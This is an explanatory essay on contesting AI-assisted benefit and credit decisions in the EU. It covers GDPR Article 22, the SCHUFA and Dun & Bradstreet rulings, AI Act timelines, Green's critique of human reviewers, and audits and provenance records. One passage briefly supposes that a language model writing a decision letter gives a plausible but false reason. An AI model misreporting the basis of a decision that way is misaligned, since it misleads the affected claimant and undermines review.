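This ranking reflects how well researchers have tested each remedy, with extra weight for tests of how people perform without AI help. A remedy near the bottom may still turn out to be among the most useful.

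| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Tested after the AI was gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hints and guiding questions | Randomised experiments with students and online participants | Yes, in an exam: no loss and no measurable gain |
| 2 | Answering first or waiting | Randomised: less acceptance of wrong advice, no gain in overall accuracy | No |
| 3 | Warnings and disclaimers | Randomised: helped in one experiment and on one of two tasks in another | No |
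| 4 | Opposing cases | Better than one unreliable adviser in one experiment, no clear difference in an older one | No |
| 5 | Using AI late | Randomised: more balanced essays, no higher scores, and worse if time is short | Yes, straight afterwards: no clear gain in recall, rating sources or comprehension |
| 6 | Explanations and confidence displays | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | No |
| 7 | Regular practice without AI | Arguments and a precedent from aviation | No trial yet |
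| 8 | AI-assisted public deliberation | Good evidence for forums run by people, mostly proposals for AI at scale | No trial yet |

Pay and feedback would also rank high, since they helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. A council could train people with feedback on old evaluations whose flaws are known, but not on the question it is about to decide.

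## Making AI decisions open to challenge

Better design can help the people who use an AI system, but many of the people the system affects never use it and just get a letter with the result. The shopkeeper who doubted the chatbot's figure at least heard someone read it out at a public meeting, whereas a person whose benefit claim fails may not know that AI played a part.

For her, a working challenge requires six things: notice that the office used AI, reasons for the decision, access to the evidence, a reviewer who can judge the case without the system, power to reverse the decision, and correction of similar cases.

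### One refused claim

In an invented case, a warehouse worker in an EU country applies for help with her rent, which is open to people whose "regular monthly income" is €1,400 or less. She normally earns €1,150 a month, but in March her employer also paid her €900 it had owed her since the previous year. An AI system reads her pay data, treats March as a typical month, puts her income at €2,050 and recommends refusal. A caseworker accepts the recommendation in under a minute.

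If a decision letter doesn't mention AI, the recipient will probably assume that a person read her payslips, and she won't think to ask what data a system used. A notice can also be too general. If an office prints "we may use automated tools" at the bottom of every letter, nobody can tell whether one was used in their own case.

The applicant can't check a reason as vague as "Your income is too high." "We put your regular monthly income at €2,050, based on March" would show her the mistake at once. The stated reason may also be false. If a language model writes the letter after the decision has been made, it may give a plausible but wrong reason, such as her savings, and she will spend her appeal arguing about that instead of the real reason.

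**Evidence.** She needs the pay record that the system used, so she can compare it with her payslips. The office may hold only the recommendation, while the software supplier holds the data and calls its method a trade secret. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon case faced a similar problem. If the office also presumes that the system's figure is correct, she could lose the appeal because she doesn't have the record.

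**The reviewer needs to be able to judge the case without the system.** That means working out the person's income from the payslips and deciding whether a one-off back payment is "regular". A reviewer who opens the same screen and confirms that €2,050 is more than €1,400 has checked almost nothing. If the system has done the full calculation for years, he may no longer know how to do it.

The word "regular" makes the reviewer's job harder, because reasonable people could disagree about what it means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a language model's interpretation of such a word typically lacks the traceable reasoning behind an institution's interpretation. The reviewer therefore has to supply his own reasons.

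A reviewer needs the power to reverse the system's decision. He may agree with a claimant but only be able to send her claim back to the same system, which will refuse it again. Or he may need a manager's signature to overrule the system but not to confirm its answer. A reversal can also come too late to help, for example if the claimant wins after eight months but lost her flat after four.

**Correction of similar cases.** Suppose the system made the same mistake with 300 other people. If one in ten appeals and half of those win, the office will correct 15 cases and leave 285. To correct the rest, it would have to search its records for back payments, reopen those claims and change the rule in the software. This part fails if the office only pays the original claimant and closes her file.

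If each of the six parts worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work for only 53 per cent of claimants. The figure could be higher because failures probably occur together: an office that sends vague letters may well keep poor records too. But some people never appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that people may withhold their views if others have repeatedly dismissed them, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are right.

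### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

A claimant may be able to appeal under ordinary national rules, whether or not the office used AI. EU law adds some rights that apply only when the office used a machine.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

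A benefits office would probably rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 doesn't list the safeguards for that exception, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has held that they must include at least the same three rights.

The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap. A caseworker approved the refusal, however briefly, so the office could argue that a person made the decision.

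The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) partly closed this gap. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

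The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation of the score, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't have the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

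The ruling should help the warehouse worker if an outside company produced the recommendation and the office nearly always follows such recommendations. It is less certain to help her if the office runs the software itself, because the Court's worry about a gap arose from a case with three parties.

The Court also set no threshold for "strongly". How often caseworkers agree with a system can't settle the matter alone, because careful caseworkers would nearly always agree with an accurate system. Their decisions in cases where the system is wrong would be better evidence.

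### What counts as an explanation

A later case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, the company told her in explaining the result that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good, although its actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford the €10 a month.

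According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, interprets this to mean that the explanation must relate to the individual case.

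The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The benefits office might write, "You would have met the income test if your regular monthly income had been €650 lower." The warehouse worker would then see that the office had her income wrong.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person seeking access may see. National law can't rule out access in every case where it would reveal a trade secret. Someone outside the company can therefore examine what it wants to withhold, but the person seeking access still needs the time and money to bring the dispute before the authority or court.

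The Austrian customer's challenge took years, and it could win her only an explanation, not the phone contract. A court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the company gave her no further information and the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce the judgment, so she had to go to court again. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the original judgment, and left the Austrian court to finish the case.

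### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a person took part, so the caseworker's approval wouldn't remove the right. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, not to a fresh decision.

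Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since a reminder of what else to check didn't stop the pilots in the flight trials from shutting down a healthy engine.

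The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including Article 86 on paper |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits |
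| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Omnibus left the general date unchanged. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether the warehouse worker could use it before then.

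She might have to wait much longer. If the office was already using its system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2030. A private lender with an equally old and unchanged system has no deadline. Her GDPR rights don't depend on any of these dates.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that affects reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support that knowledge. However, the European Union set out how public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about an AI system through market regulators, so an equality body might see records that a claimant can't get.

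Article 22 and Article 86 both concern a person's own decision. Neither requires the office to look for the other 300 people.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement nevertheless makes a flawed system look safe, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt one. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who was supposed to catch the error.

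Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that evidence supports any human oversight they propose. Agencies could use the algorithm only after public review of their case and democratic approval.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions with an AI system and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors misses 40, and one who catches 42 per cent misses 29. Both rates come from Shaw and Nave's laboratory reasoning test, where people who received pay and feedback achieved the higher one. These rates are not estimates for caseworkers, who know the rules and can look at the file.

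A reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. The better reviewer fixes 21 errors, so she adds more errors than she removes if she reverses more than 21 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.2 per cent. People who received pay and feedback in the same laboratory test rejected 7.8 per cent of correct answers. At that rate, she would reverse about 74 correct decisions.

Appeals give a reviewer a better chance of correcting more errors than she introduces, because people with wrong decisions have more reason to appeal. Suppose 30 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 70 of the 950 with correct ones. If her error rates are the same as they would be without appeals, she would fix about 13 wrong decisions and wrongly overturn five or six correct ones. But 37 of the original errors would remain, including the 20 that nobody appealed.

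If 40 of the 50 errors came from counting back pay as regular income, correcting that rule would fix more of them than either reviewer could. This supports Green's view that having a person check each case is a poor substitute for examining the system.

The best reply to Green is that reviewers can sometimes spot a system's mistakes, especially when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in the United States where a screening tool had displayed some incorrect risk scores. Although staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool, they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, a protection that full automation would have removed.

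Evidence from Poland is less encouraging. Job centres there used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Nobody knows how many errors the software made, so we can't tell how many the staff missed. If it was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, for example, staff corrected fewer than a fifth of its errors.

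Green's proposal allows reviewers where there is evidence that they help. An office could test this by including old claims with known answers in reviewers' work, then publishing how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they overturned. Accountability is another reason to keep reviewers, because the warehouse worker can explain to a person why back pay isn't regular income and hold that person to their answer.

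### Designing systems that people can challenge

Some researchers want designers to plan for disputes from the start. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) draws on earlier research to propose a framework of system features and development practices. The features include explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include bringing people who disagree with one another into the development process and monitoring the system after launch. The paper doesn't test whether these features and practices lead to better decisions.

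The benefits office could show the warehouse worker the €2,050 figure before deciding, with a button marked "This is not my regular income" and a place to upload payslips. The AI arbitrator for construction disputes already lets the parties correct its summary in a similar way. If 200 of 1,000 claimants used the button and each response took 20 minutes to check, the office would need about 67 hours of staff time. It could recover some of that time if fewer people appealed later. It could also track which figures people disputed most often, which would help it find the back pay rule.

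A better appeals process may not make people feel better treated. For *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in an online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Some participants objected to the purpose of the moderation or to automation itself, which an appeal against a single decision can't change. But the experiment measured how people felt, and an appeal can correct a mistake without improving how they feel about the system.

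### Records, audits and knowledge sanctuaries

A reviewer can't reconstruct a decision if nobody kept a record of it. Marchal and colleagues propose provenance chains, which are digitally signed records of where information came from and what happened to it. When one AI system asks another for information, a log would store the question, its purpose, the answer, and the sources used, with the weight given to each. For the warehouse worker's claim, a similar record would include the pay file, the software version, the rule for "regular" income, and the time the caseworker spent. She could use it as evidence, and the office could search the same records for the other 300 people.

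Storing a page of text for each claim would cost little, but connecting old software and controlling who can read the records would probably cost far more. Marchal and colleagues also warn that tracking who did what can make surveillance easier. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a record, but not that its pay data were right.

Developers have already built parts of this. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a watermark to AI-generated content, but the watermark doesn't show how the system weighed its evidence. Keeping full records of exchanges between AI systems is still a proposal, as is using a third "verifier" system to settle conflicts between two others. The verifier would do little good if all three systems made the same mistakes.

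In an **independent audit**, outsiders check a system's decisions. If they recalculated 400 random claims and found 5 per cent wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate would be about 3 to 7 per cent. At 45 minutes a claim, this would take one person 300 hours, or eight weeks. Checking only 50 claims would take one week, but if the back pay mistake affected 4 per cent of claims, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the 50 contained it.

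Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers their tools, and outsiders can't tell which tools it covers. A public register of the tools in use would make an audit law easier to enforce.

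Auditors and reviewers also need a reference to check the system against. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them. A similar collection for benefits could contain the rules as they stood on each date and past claims that people decided without AI. A reviewer could then read the original rule on "regular" income instead of an AI summary, and auditors could test new software against decisions that didn't come from older software.

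Most of the cost would be labour. If two people independently decided 500 sample claims, each spending 45 minutes per claim, they would need 750 hours in total. They would also have to update the collection whenever the rules changed. Libraries and archives have long done similar work, but Marchal and colleagues report no trial of a sanctuary built for checking AI.

Someone would also have to decide what goes into a sanctuary. That is fairly easy for the text of a law. It is harder for a question like whether the speed limit worked, because storing a single vetted answer would only move the authority from a chatbot to a committee. The sanctuary should instead keep the police log, all twelve studies and the main competing interpretations of them.

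Marchal and colleagues also suggest publicly logging significant changes to AI models and retracting outputs that prove false. Similarly, if a benefits office found that its system had counted back pay as regular income, it could publish a notice of the error and the dates it covered, and reopen every affected claim without waiting for people to appeal.
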